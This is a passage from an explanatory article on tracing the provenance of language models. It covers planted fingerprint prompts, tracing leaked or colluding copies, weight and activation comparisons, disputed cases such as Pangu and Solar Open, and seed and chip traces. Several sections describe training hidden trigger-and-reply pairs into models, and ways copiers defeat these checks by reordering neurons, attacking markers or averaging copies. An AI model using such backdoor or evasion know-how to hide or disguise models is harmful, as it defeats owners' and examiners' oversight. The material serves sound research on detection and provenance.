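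They look for words just outside the likely ones. Take the invented prompt "The best topping for pancakes is", and suppose that the original model gives these probabilities for the next word:

| Word | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| syrup | 45% | 45% |
| butter | 22% | 67% |
| honey | 14% | 81% |
| jam | 5% | 86% |
| cream | 4% | 90% |
| lemon | 3% | 93% |

The owner goes down the list until the total probability reaches 80%, which here takes three words, and then picks one of the next three at random. If the pick is "lemon", the owner trains the model to give that answer. "Lemon" is a reasonable answer about pancakes, but the original model would seldom give it. In the experiments, the original model gave the chosen answer an average probability of 1.4%.

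Two precautions limit the damage to the model. After every training step, Nasery and colleagues averaged the new weights with the original ones, with the originals counting for three quarters. They also mixed text written by the original model into the training data. With these precautions, they planted 24,576 markers in Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could, with little loss on a standard set of benchmarks.

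They then fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset, and counted a marker as surviving if the planted word was still the most probable reply. More of their markers survived than markers from either of the two earlier designs they tested. One of those designs used random tokens as prompts, and the other used English prompts with random replies.

The owner does not need all of them to survive. Because the owner picks at random from three words, an unrelated model can match a given marker with a probability of at most one third. Nasery and colleagues show that if the owner tests M markers and requires more than m matches, then

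false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

With 100 markers and a threshold of 60, the false-positive rate is at most about 1 in 1.5 million, and the test would still work if fine-tuning had erased more than a third of the markers. The true rate is probably far lower. An unmarked copy of the original model would match none of the markers if it always chose its most probable word, since the planted words are never its first choice. An owner with 24,576 markers could run 245 such tests without reusing a prompt.

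System prompts can also stop the markers from working. When Russinovich and colleagues tried the scheme on Llama 3 8B Instruct, every marker worked under an ordinary system prompt, but fewer than 10% did when the prompt changed the model's style. A setting that adapts the training to chat models raised this to about 90%, but the model then followed system prompts less reliably when answering ordinary questions. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports a test in which a deliberate attack disabled all 16 markers and reduced the model's usefulness by less than 5%.

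A more recent method, described in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), does not rely on fixed prompts. It trains the model to use certain sentence structures whenever it writes about a chosen subject. The owner checks for this pattern by asking natural questions on that subject that were not in the training data. Blocking the questions from one check would not remove the pattern, so the owner could check again with new questions.

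### Tracing a leaked copy

An owner who gives a model to several customers can plant different markers in each copy. If a copy leaks, the owner can send it every customer's secret prompts and see which ones work. Mistral made Miqu so it could start working with "a few selected customers", according to a statement by Arthur Mensch quoted in VentureBeat. If each customer's copy had a different watermark, Mistral could have used the watermark to identify whose copy had leaked.

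The markers could not have identified the person who leaked the model. The leaked copy would have carried the same markers whether the leaker was an employee of the customer, an intruder on the customer's network or a Mistral employee with access to that copy. Mistral would still have needed access logs or a confession to find that out.

Putting a different marker in each customer's copy normally requires a separate training run for each one. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes an alternative in which the owner trains a second network once. That network then converts a written description of a marker into the weight changes that produce it.

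### When recipients work together

Film distributors have the same problem when they send a new film to reviewers. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains the classic solution, in which the distributor gives each reviewer a code word and hides one letter of it in each of several scenes. A group of reviewers can try to avoid being identified by combining scenes from their copies before leaking the film. If the code words are suitably designed, the distributor can still identify at least one member, as long as the group is no larger than the code allows for. In general it can't be sure of identifying more than one, since the group could leak one member's copy unaltered.

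Two customers who each have a copy of a language model can send every request to both copies and pass on only the answers that agree. If each marker is in only one copy, the other copy will give a different answer and the marker will never show. The copies therefore have to share some markers. Suppose the owner puts one marker in the copies of customers A and B, another in those of B and C, and a third in those of A and C. If A and B do this, only the marker they share still works, which points to them. If C leaks a copy alone, the two markers in C's copy work and the one shared by A and B doesn't.

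Russinovich and colleagues propose a version with two shared markers for every pair of customers, which requires at least N(N − 1) markers for N copies. That is 90 markers for ten customers but about 4.2 million for 2,048. If the markers were shared only by pairs, three customers who passed on only the answers that all three of their copies gave would also remove every marker.

Nasery and colleagues instead put each marker in a random selection of the copies, so that any small group is likely to have some in common. The owner then gives each customer a score, based on how many of the markers that still work were in that customer's copy, and accuses the one with the highest score. With 2,048 copies and three colluders, about 500 markers per copy were enough. The number of markers that guarantees success grows in proportion to

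2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ)

for K colluders, N copies and a probability δ of failing to catch anyone. More customers cost little, because N appears only inside the logarithm. More colluders cost a lot. The part of the formula that depends on K is 32 for two colluders, 648 for three and 16,384 for four, so guarding against a fourth colluder takes about 25 times as many markers as guarding against three.

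Colluders who have the weights can also merge their copies by averaging them. The evidence comes mainly from federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data and each receives copies of it. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that ordinary markers identified a single leaker well but failed to identify the colluders after participants had averaged their copies. Its own method averages random groups of copies during training to make the markers survive averaging. This also gave reasonable protection against merging that took each layer from a randomly chosen copy.

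*ZK-Trace* (2026) tested another scheme on small models that classify images or detect interference with satellite navigation. Each model had ten copies, each with a mark in its weights. The scheme traced all 160 single copies and 712 of 720 models made by averaging two copies, without accusing anyone innocent. Marks designed to withstand three colluders reduced each copy's accuracy by about 5 or 6 percentage points. These results may not carry over to large language models, or to ten colluders instead of two.

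### What planted markers cost

Chain & Hash was less damaging, changing most of the marked models' benchmark scores by less than 2%. However, the natural questions lowered Llama 3 8B's score on school mathematics problems by 6%, and each type of question lowered Phi-3-mini's by about 3%. The planted replies also appeared in under 1% of answers to other questions. A customer might also object on principle, because the owner has trained the model to disregard the customer's instructions whenever it receives certain inputs.

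Every check also exposes the prompts to whoever runs the suspect model. Natural prompts may go unnoticed among ordinary traffic, but the owner can't convince the public without publishing the prompts. Showing them only to a court-appointed expert would keep them secret, but everyone else would have to trust the expert.

If the owner detects no markers in the suspect model, they learn much less than they would from a match. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and new system prompts among the changes that can weaken markers. The suspect model may also descend from a version that the owner released without markers.

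That last possibility is common. Meta can't add a marker to copies of Llama 2 that people have already downloaded, or to models they have built from them. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, point out that updating the base model with a better method wouldn't change its existing descendants, so someone would have to mark each one separately.

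## Comparing the weights of two models

An examiner with white-box access to two models can compare their weights directly. The comparison needs no preparation before release, so it works for models that are already public, such as Llama 2. It also can't be affected by a system prompt.

### How far training moves the weights

The simplest measure is cosine similarity. With each model's weights written as one long list, it is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the two lists' norms (a list's norm is the square root of its sum of squares). It is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for long, unrelated ones. For two random lists of 16.8 million numbers, the size of one weight matrix in a typical 7-billion-weight model, the similarity typically differs from 0 by about 0.0002.

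Fine-tuning usually leaves the similarity close to 1, because the original training has already produced weights that work. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the similarity for models made from Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens. Vicuna, a chatbot trained on another 370 million tokens, had a similarity of 0.9986. Llemma, a mathematics model trained on about 700 billion additional tokens, had a similarity of 0.51, still far above the average of 0.03 for unrelated models.

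### Different weights, same model

This comparison relies on each weight staying in its place, and someone who wants to hide a copy can move the weights without changing what the model does. A network with two neurons is enough to show how. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and each neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise:

- neuron A = 2x₁ + x₂
- neuron B = −x₁ + 3x₂
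- output = A − B

If both inputs are 1, A is 3, B is 2 and the output is 1. Putting B before A in the file, and swapping their output weights to match, doesn't change the network's output for any input. But the list of six weights changes from (2, 1, −1, 3, 1, −1) to (−1, 3, 2, 1, −1, 1), and the cosine similarity of these lists is exactly 0.

Rescaling weights can also leave a model's output unchanged. For example, dividing neuron A's output weight by 10 cancels the effect of multiplying its two input weights by 10. Some parts of a language model also allow rotation, which mixes many weights together. The attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, compute two lists of numbers called a query and a key and multiply them together. Applying the same rotation to both lists leaves the result unchanged.

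These changes require no training and don't reduce performance. When Tang and colleagues reordered Llama 3.1 8B in every way they could, its direct similarity to the original fell to 0.04, about the same as an unrelated model's.

### Products that cancel the change

In the two-neuron network, multiply each neuron's input weights by its output weight and add the results:

- original: 1 × (2, 1) − 1 × (−1, 3) = (3, −2)
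- swapped: −1 × (−1, 3) + 1 × (2, 1) = (3, −2)
- rescaled: 0.1 × (20, 10) − 1 × (−1, 3) = (3, −2)

Swapping only changes the order in which the terms are added, and the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel, so this product is the same for all three versions. It doesn't fully describe the network, because it ignores the rule that turns negative sums into zero.

HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and others published in 2024, applies this idea to language models. It multiplies together matrices from the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which contain neurons like those above. It also multiplies in the embeddings of selected tokens, which are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them. This cancels any reordering of the model's main internal list. In Tang and colleagues' tests, HuRef's products gave a similarity of 1.0000 after every kind of reordering.

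They were less robust to long further training than the direct comparison was, presumably because multiplying several matrices compounds the changes in each.

| Model made from Llama 2 7B | Further training, in tokens | Direct cosine similarity | HuRef's products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.9986 | 0.9941 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9996 | 0.9993 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.9276 | 0.4626 |
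| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.5333 | 0.0175 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.5081 | 0.0159 |

An examiner can therefore use both methods. The direct comparison is more likely to detect an undisguised descendant that has had a lot of extra training, while HuRef is more likely to detect a lightly trained copy that someone has disguised.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced GhostSpec, which uses singular values. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches lists in its main directions. The input weights of the two-neuron network form a matrix with singular values of about 3.2 and 2.2. Swapping the neurons does not change these values, but multiplying neuron A's input weights by 10 changes them to about 22.4 and 3.1. GhostSpec therefore takes the singular values of matrix products in which such rescaling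 cancels. It uses two products per layer: the query matrix times the key matrix, and the value matrix times the output matrix. The value and output matrices determine what information attention passes on.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning mainly affects directions with small singular values. GhostSpec keeps only the larger singular values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and measures how far apart the two models' values are. If the models have different numbers of layers, it searches for the best way to match their layers, with a penalty for skipping any.

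Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs of models, all involving Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. The better of two versions reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.987 out of 1. GhostSpec recognised copies of Llama 2 with 70% of their weights set to zero, smaller models made by removing parts of it, merged models and a model with eight parallel sub-networks in place of one. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise its F1 on the same 55 pairs. The similarity to Llama 2 was 0.50 for one unrelated model, OPT-6.7B, and 0 for another, Qwen2.5-7B.

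### An exact test of independence

The methods so far give similarity scores, and the examiner still has to find out how high unrelated models score. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for that step when the models have the same architecture. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which holds if both began from separately drawn random weights. Two models count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs, so the test is meant to detect copied weights, not distillation.

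The test makes use of the reordering that defeats a direct comparison. Before training, nothing distinguishes one neuron in a layer from another, and the usual training rules ignore a neuron's position. If the random starting weights had come out in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its neurons in that order. Every reordering of the finished model was therefore just as likely to occur as the real one. The procedure has four steps:

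1. Measure the similarity between model 1 and model 2.
2. Shuffle the neurons of model 1 at random, adjusting the connected weights so that it still works the same way, and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat this until there are T shuffled copies.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to model 2 as the real model 1 is. The p-value is (that count + 1) ÷ (T + 1).

Suppose T is 99 and the real model is more similar to model 2 than any of the copies is. If the models were independent, the real order would be no more likely than the other 99 to match model 2 best, so this would happen only one time in 100 and the p-value is 0.01. This figure is exact whatever data the models were trained on. The test also assumes nothing about how model 2 was trained, so an owner can test a suspect model without trusting its developer.

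The two-neuron network has only two possible orders, so its p-value cannot be below a half. A real layer has thousands of neurons, but shuffling them enough times to reach a tiny p-value would take too long. Zhu and colleagues therefore also pair each neuron in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, and check whether the pairs follow the original order. In a plain fine-tune, each neuron pairs with the one in the same position, whereas the pairing between independent models is random. Even with only ten neurons, the probability of a perfect match by chance would be 1 in 3.6 million.

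They ran these tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with Llama 2's architecture. All 69 pairs that were not independent had extremely small p-values, including those involving Llemma. The tests also confirmed that the leaked Miqu model derives from Llama 2 70B, as Arthur Mensch had said.

Someone who copies a model, fine-tunes it and then shuffles its neurons can still evade this test. Zhu and colleagues' second test handles such cases by first matching neurons according to how they respond to inputs. Its result behaved like a p-value on the 141 independent pairs, though it is not an exact one, and was almost zero for every dependent pair they tried. The test also works on models with different architectures and can identify which parts they share. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models, and it found layers that StripedHyena-7B shares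 with Mistral 7B, which has a different design.

### Comparing activations

An examiner can also run both models on the same texts and compare their activations, the numbers that the layers compute. REEF, published by Jie Zhang and others in 2024, does this with 200 texts. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar the activations are at one layer of each model.

CKA compares two models without matching up their neurons. For each model, it makes a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of texts. It then adjusts each table so that its rows and columns average zero, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two tables. If, in each model, texts 1 and 2 produce similar activations and text 3 produces different ones, the tables match, whatever order the neurons are in.

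Tang and colleagues found two problems with this, the first of which is a statistical bias. They generated two unrelated sets of random activations for 200 texts, with 8,192 numbers per text, and CKA gave a similarity of 0.976. With so many numbers per text, each text resembles itself far more than any other. The largest values in both tables of similarities between texts therefore lie on the diagonal, which makes the tables match. A corrected formula reduced the figure to 0.001.

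The other problem remains after the correction. Seven models with no known derivation between them had similarities of 0.61 to 0.80. Replacing their weights with random ones lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46, so training had made most of the models more alike, which is plausible when models learn the same task from similar text. In the corrected comparison, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to Qwen2.5-7B, which it does not derive from, than to its own chat version.

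TrFP, the method that Tang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, measures how the activations change from layer to layer. For each text and layer it records three numbers:

- the size of the change the layer makes, relative to the size of its input
- the difference between that figure and the previous layer's
- the total distance the activations have moved since the first layer

These all use lengths, which reordering does not change. TrFP uses 200 texts that the owner keeps secret. Tang and colleagues compared it with other methods on 14 source models and 56 candidates from seven families, counting any similarity of at least 0.5 as a match.

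| Method | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cosine similarity | 91.7% of 84 | 0% of 588 |
| HuRef's products | 93.9% of 98 | 0% of 672 |
| REEF | 100% of 98 | 100% of 672 |
| TrFP | 100% of 98 | 0% of 672 |

At this threshold, a match from REEF has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence that two models are related. A higher threshold would help, since related pairs scored 0.89 on average and unrelated pairs 0.73. When Wang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method in their own tests, REEF reached an F1 of 0.96. An examiner who relies on REEF therefore needs scores for many unrelated models of the same kind.

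TrFP's results are promising. In further tests, the similarity it measured stayed above 0.999 after fine-tuning, even for Llemma, and averaged 0.91 after pruning, 0.88 after quantization and 0.81 after merging. But the 672 unrelated pairs come from seven families, which can be paired in only 21 ways, so the pairs are far from independent. An independent test on more families would show whether the false positive rate stays low.

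Another approach compares how models represent requests they should refuse. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, gave each model about 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. At each layer they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, then averaged the resulting directions over the middle layers. They call the result a refusal vector and compare two models by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

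In a test with 76 derived models and six candidate families, the closest vector to each model's own always belonged to the right family. Similarity to the parent was at least 0.97 after quantization, 0.68 to 0.93 after full fine-tuning, 0.67 to 0.79 after merging, and about 0.5 after safety training was undone. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity of about 0.3 to other descendants of the same model. Independently trained models had similarities below 0.1, so even these lower scores stood out.

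Refusal vectors depend on the order of a model's activations. Unrelated models could have near-zero similarity simply because their activations are in unrelated orders. Reordering a copied model's main list of activations would probably also reduce its similarity to the original to near zero. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they did not test deliberate attacks.

### Comparing the predicted tokens

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026) compares what models are about to write. It gives each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each sentence, it converts the activations near the last layer into token scores and keeps the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The similarity of two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged over the sentences. If two lists share 10 tokens, the similarity for that sentence is 10 ÷ 30, or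 0.33.

One study used 32 models to measure how similarity varied with the relationship between two models. Models with the same tokenizer tend to share tokens whatever the question, so the study also subtracted the overlap between answers to different questions.

| Relationship | Similarity | After subtracting chance overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.39 | 0.33 |
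| Same family, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only training data were at least as similar as models that shared weights, though each group had only three pairs. A high score could therefore mean derivation or shared data. The AUROC for telling pairs in the same family from other pairs was 0.86. When Wu and colleagues looked for the parents of five models that DeepSeek had made from Qwen and Llama, the true parent ranked first once and second four times among 33 candidates. They recommend using TokenPrint to narrow down the candidates, not as proof.

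Similarity to the original was 0.92 after quantization to 8 bits and 0.82 to 0.85 after quantization to 4 bits. The highest similarity between two different models in the set was 0.81, for a base model and its chat version. TokenPrint is also useful without the weights if a service returns its most probable tokens. The AUROC was 0.87 with only the top five tokens at the final output.

### Cisco's toolkit

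The Model Provenance Kit, which Cisco released as open-source software in April 2026, combines several comparisons. It can compare two models or search for a model's closest relatives in a database of about 150 base models. It works in two stages. The first reads only the configuration files, which describe each model's architecture. If these don't settle the matter, the second stage calculates five signals from the weights:

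- Embedding anchor similarity compares how selected tokens' embeddings relate to each other in each model, much as CKA compares texts.
- Embedding norm distribution compares the spread of the embeddings' lengths, which partly reflects how common each token was in training.
- The norm layer fingerprint is the cosine similarity of the models' normalisation weights, a small set of factors that rescale the activations between layers.
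- The layer energy profile compares the overall size of the weights at each depth.
- The last signal compares the weights of corresponding layers. Cisco's announcement describes a direct comparison of values, and the software's documentation describes a comparison of statistics for each layer.

The kit combines these into one score. It also compares tokenizers but, since these are easy to borrow, ignores them in its verdict.

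The kit made four errors in 111 pairs, an accuracy of 96.4%. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized model, and shared tokenizers did not cause errors. Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers of half the width, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the precision Help Net Security reported, which implies one false match. The accuracy is also probably optimistic, because the developers used the same 111 pairs to decide how much each of the five signals should count, according to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*.

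A more serious problem is that the kit's first stage labels two models a "Confirmed Match" if their architecture specifications are identical, regardless of the weight signals. This conflicts with Cisco's own standard for provenance claims, which gives Llama 2 and Open LLaMA as an example of two models with the same architecture but separately trained weights. Cisco's announcement of the kit also notes that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights.

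In Cisco's test, the kit correctly classified Open LLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated, presumably because their configuration files differ in some detail. But it would apparently report a confirmed match between Llama 2 and a model trained from scratch with an unchanged copy of Llama 2's file, or between two of the models that Suzuki and colleagues trained with only the random seed changed. Almost every plain fine-tune keeps its parent's specifications, so the value of a match depends on how often independent teams use the same specifications. If a project sets out to reproduce a known architecture, a match is expected whether or not it copied any weights, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

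The rule saves time because comparing configuration files takes milliseconds, and it may be reasonable for sorting a company's own models. When an accusation is involved, the examiner should look at the weight signals whatever the result of the first stage. Chang and colleagues, who used a later version of the kit to study NVIDIA's Nemotron models, ranked models by the weight-only score and did not use the architecture rule.

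### Pangu and Qwen

At the end of June 2025, Huawei published the weights of its 72-billion-parameter model Pangu Pro MoE. In a mixture of experts (MoE), each layer has many parallel sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A company can turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying its feed-forward layers and training further, a process called upcycling.

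*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes the method behind the claim. The examiner calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each attention layer's query, key, value and output matrices. This gives four curves per model, showing how the spread of the weights changes with depth. The examiner then normalises the curves and correlates those of one model with those of another. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. It also reports similar patterns in the attention layers' bias terms, which Qwen uses and many other open models leave out.

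Both models have 48 layers, so each curve reduces billions of weights to 48 numbers. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the curves are usually smooth, and smooth curves can easily correlate by chance. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise.

The significance of a high correlation depends on how high unrelated models score. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* tested many models, but apart from Pangu they all belonged to the Qwen, Llama or OLMoE families, so there were few independent comparisons. In a reply on GitHub, Pangu's developers applied the same method to Baichuan2-13B, from another Chinese company, and reported correlations of 0.86 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.87 with Qwen1.5-14B. If those figures are right, 0.927 is only slightly higher than one might find between separately trained models of similar size.

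Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the claim on July 5. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and had designed key parts of the architecture itself. It acknowledged using some of others' open-source code and said it had followed the licences. An anonymous letter, whose writer claimed to work on Pangu, then accused the lab of building other Pangu models on competitors' weights. Nobody publicly confirmed the letter's account.

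Wang and colleagues later ran GhostSpec on the same models. Pangu had a similarity of 0.93 to Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 to OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which NVIDIA made from Qwen2.5-14B. By comparison, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a known relative, had a similarity of 0.87 to Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu's similarity was 0.00 to Llama 2 13B and 0.35 to Yi-1.5-9B.

This is stronger evidence than the original correlation, because the method is more detailed and most of the unrelated models scored near zero. However, of the 18 pairs that had no documented derivation and did not involve Pangu, one scored 0.55 and another, Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B, scored 0.78. With so few pairs, the chance of an unrelated model reaching 0.93 could still be several per cent or more. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a potential connection that needs further evidence. Both sets of weights are public, so matching individual neurons,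 as Zhu and colleagues do, could provide that evidence. No court or independent examiner is known to have settled the dispute, and Huawei has maintained its denial.

### Solar Open and GLM

On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the South Korean company Sionic AI, accused another Korean company, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme to develop Korean models from scratch, and it could have lost its place if its model was built on Chinese weights.

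Ko's main evidence was that the two models' normalisation weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. For most weights, that would be overwhelming evidence of copying. But normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Take these two lists:

- 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0
- 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9

They depart from 1 in completely different places, yet their cosine similarity is 0.995. In general, if two long lists have the same mean m and vary independently around it with standard deviation s, their similarity is about

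m² ÷ (m² + s²)

When s is 10% of m, the cosine similarity of two independent lists is 0.99. Subtracting each list's mean first turns the cosine into an ordinary correlation, which is about 0 for independent lists.

Ko compared the result with the similarity between different layers of one model, which was much lower. Normalisation weights change with depth in similar ways across many models, so the baseline should have come from the same layers of models under no suspicion. Other developers soon made that comparison using Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and found similarly high values. Cisco's norm layer fingerprint uses Ko's measure, so it also needs a baseline from models under no suspicion.

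Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session in Seoul on January 2. He showed training logs and intermediate versions of the model to support the company's statement that training had started from random weights. He also pointed out that normalisation weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model. Critics had also noticed traces of Zhipu's code in the published files. Upstage said it had reused openly licensed code for running the model, which is different from copying weights.

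Ko apologised the next day for publishing the claim without checking it more rigorously. In mid-January the government announced the teams that would continue in its programme, including Upstage.

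## Traces of a model's random starting values

Kim Sung-hoon defended Solar Open by saying that its training had started from random weights. Software generates these weights, and it will generate exactly the same ones if run with the same settings. If a finished model still contains traces of its starting values, an examiner can sometimes work out what those values were, and even what kind of chip produced them.

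### Seeds and untouched weights

Setting a model's weights before training is called initialization. Most weights start as small random numbers, because two neurons with identical starting weights would receive identical corrections and never become different. The numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation whose output looks random. A toy version is the rule "multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16". If the starting number, called the seed, is 7, the rule always gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on.

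Training changes most of these numbers but can leave some alone. A tokenizer's vocabulary usually includes tokens reserved for later use and others that never occur in the training data. The model uses a token's embedding only when that token appears in the input, so the training text doesn't affect the embeddings of these unused tokens. Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which makes these embeddings smaller but keeps their pattern. The weights that training does adjust can also keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

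### SeedPrints

Even an untrained model gives some tokens much higher scores than others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With one seed, the model's most frequent prediction was the same token at all three sequence lengths tested. With another seed, it was a different token, which the model predicted for 10.2% of the longest sequences. If every token had been equally likely, the figure would have been about 0.002%.

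Li and colleagues trace this to two parts of the architecture. The feed-forward layers let positive sums through and block most negative ones, so a neuron's average output is above zero whatever the input. The next set of random weights turns those averages into a shift that has the same direction for every input, and that direction depends on the seed. The attention layers then average over the tokens in a sequence, which cancels much of what distinguishes one input from another but leaves the shared shift. Tokens whose output weights point in the direction of the shift get the highest scores.

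The effect was much weaker in a small model with Llama 2's design. Its most frequent prediction came up only 6 to 9 times in 10,000, and it changed with the length of the sequence. A list of favourite tokens would therefore be a poor fingerprint. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, look for something finer, which takes four steps and requires the weights of both models:

1. Feed both models the same random inputs. These are sequences of random numbers in place of embeddings, so neither model can reply with memorised text.
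2. Average each output over all the inputs. An output here is either a token's score or one of the activations just before the scores. List the outputs with the lowest averages in each model, and keep those that are on both lists.
3. For each output kept, rank the inputs by how high the output was, and calculate the correlation between the two models' rankings.
4. Compare these correlations with ones calculated from random noise. If they are higher, with a p-value below 0.01, conclude that the models have a common origin.

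The correlation in step 3 is Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of inputs and checks whether the two models put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Three inputs make three pairs. If the models order two pairs the same way and one pair differently, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Real values are far smaller. In one model, the average correlation between the trained version and its starting version was about 0.006. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone would typically shift the figure for a single token by at least that much, so the test works only by pooling many outputs.

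Tong and colleagues trained small Llama-style and Qwen-style models on about 10 billion tokens, with four seeds for each style. All eight trained models matched their own starting versions. In 20 comparisons between models with different seeds, some of which were trained on the same data in the same order, the lowest p-value was 0.026.

Tong and colleagues criticize other fingerprints because researchers have mostly tested them on fine-tuned models. Pretraining has already given these models stable features, which fine-tuning barely changes. The 2026 conference version of *SeedPrints* warns that such tests may give a false sense of safety. A model is harder to trace when someone takes an early version and does most of the pretraining themselves, because features that emerge late in training don't yet exist in the stolen version. When Tong and colleagues compared untrained models with their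 trained versions, REEF gave similarities of 0.33 to 0.38, well below their match threshold of 0.8.

Their other main evidence comes from a Llama-style model that they pretrained on web pages and then trained further on computer code. They compared the result with its parent and with a model that had a different seed but had gone through the same kinds of training.

| Method | Descendant and parent | Unrelated model and the same parent |
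|---|---|---|
| Direct cosine similarity | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| HuRef's products | 0.123 | 0.026 |
| REEF | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| Spread of attention weights (the method used on Pangu) | 0.489 | 0.445 |
| SeedPrints (p-value, from activations) | about 10⁻⁶⁹ | 0.83 |

All four older methods missed the descendant at a threshold of 0.8, and REEF even scored the unrelated model higher. But the two methods that compare weights directly scored the descendant clearly higher than the unrelated model, and a threshold based on unrelated models would have caught it. In the same experiment with a Qwen-style model, both weight methods scored the descendant above 0.97. So the claim that existing fingerprints are unreliable across pretraining holds better for REEF than for weight comparison. Tong and colleagues left out the independence test by Zhu and others, which also relies on separate random starts and easily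 recognised a Llama 2 descendant trained on an extra 700 billion tokens.

SeedPrints recognised all five descendants of Llama 2 7B tested, but the evidence was weaker for those that had been trained further. The p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna, 0.0005 for a medical model trained on another 48 billion tokens, and 0.002 for Code Llama, which was trained on another 500 billion. A result like Code Llama's is useful when there is one suspect but too weak for searching a large repository of models.

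On a benchmark of 58 published models, the share of derived models that SeedPrints recognised exceeded its false positive rate by 99.2 percentage points, about as good as the best older methods. (For fine-tuned models, the preprint reports perfect separation on one measure but an AUROC of 0.97, which is inconsistent because perfect separation would make the AUROC 1.) The benchmark's "distillation" category contains models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which started from Qwen's weights and then learned from the outputs of another model, its teacher. SeedPrints traces the weights, so it should match such a model to Qwen and find no link to the teacher.

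The signal also remains detectable during large-scale pretraining, according to the abstract of the conference paper (Tong and others, 2026). It is less clear how an owner could use a match. Tong and colleagues concede that a seed has no clear status in copyright law, and a match with an untrained model shows only that the two models began from the same random numbers.

### Finding the chip

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, investigated which chips had generated models' starting values. On November 12, 2026, his nonprofit group, Unemployment Labs, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. It concludes that six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group contain starting values generated the way Nvidia's Blackwell chips generate them. Exporting those chips to China requires a US licence.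 Earlier models from the same four companies match Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

The chip leaves a trace because it divides the work. PyTorch, the software that most developers use to build models, generates random numbers on a graphics chip with an algorithm called Philox. Thousands of parallel workers, called threads, each produce their own sequence from the shared seed. They take turns filling positions in the list of weights, so the number of workers decides where each value lands. In this small example, A1 is the first number from worker A, A2 is the second, and so on:

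| Position in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four workers | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

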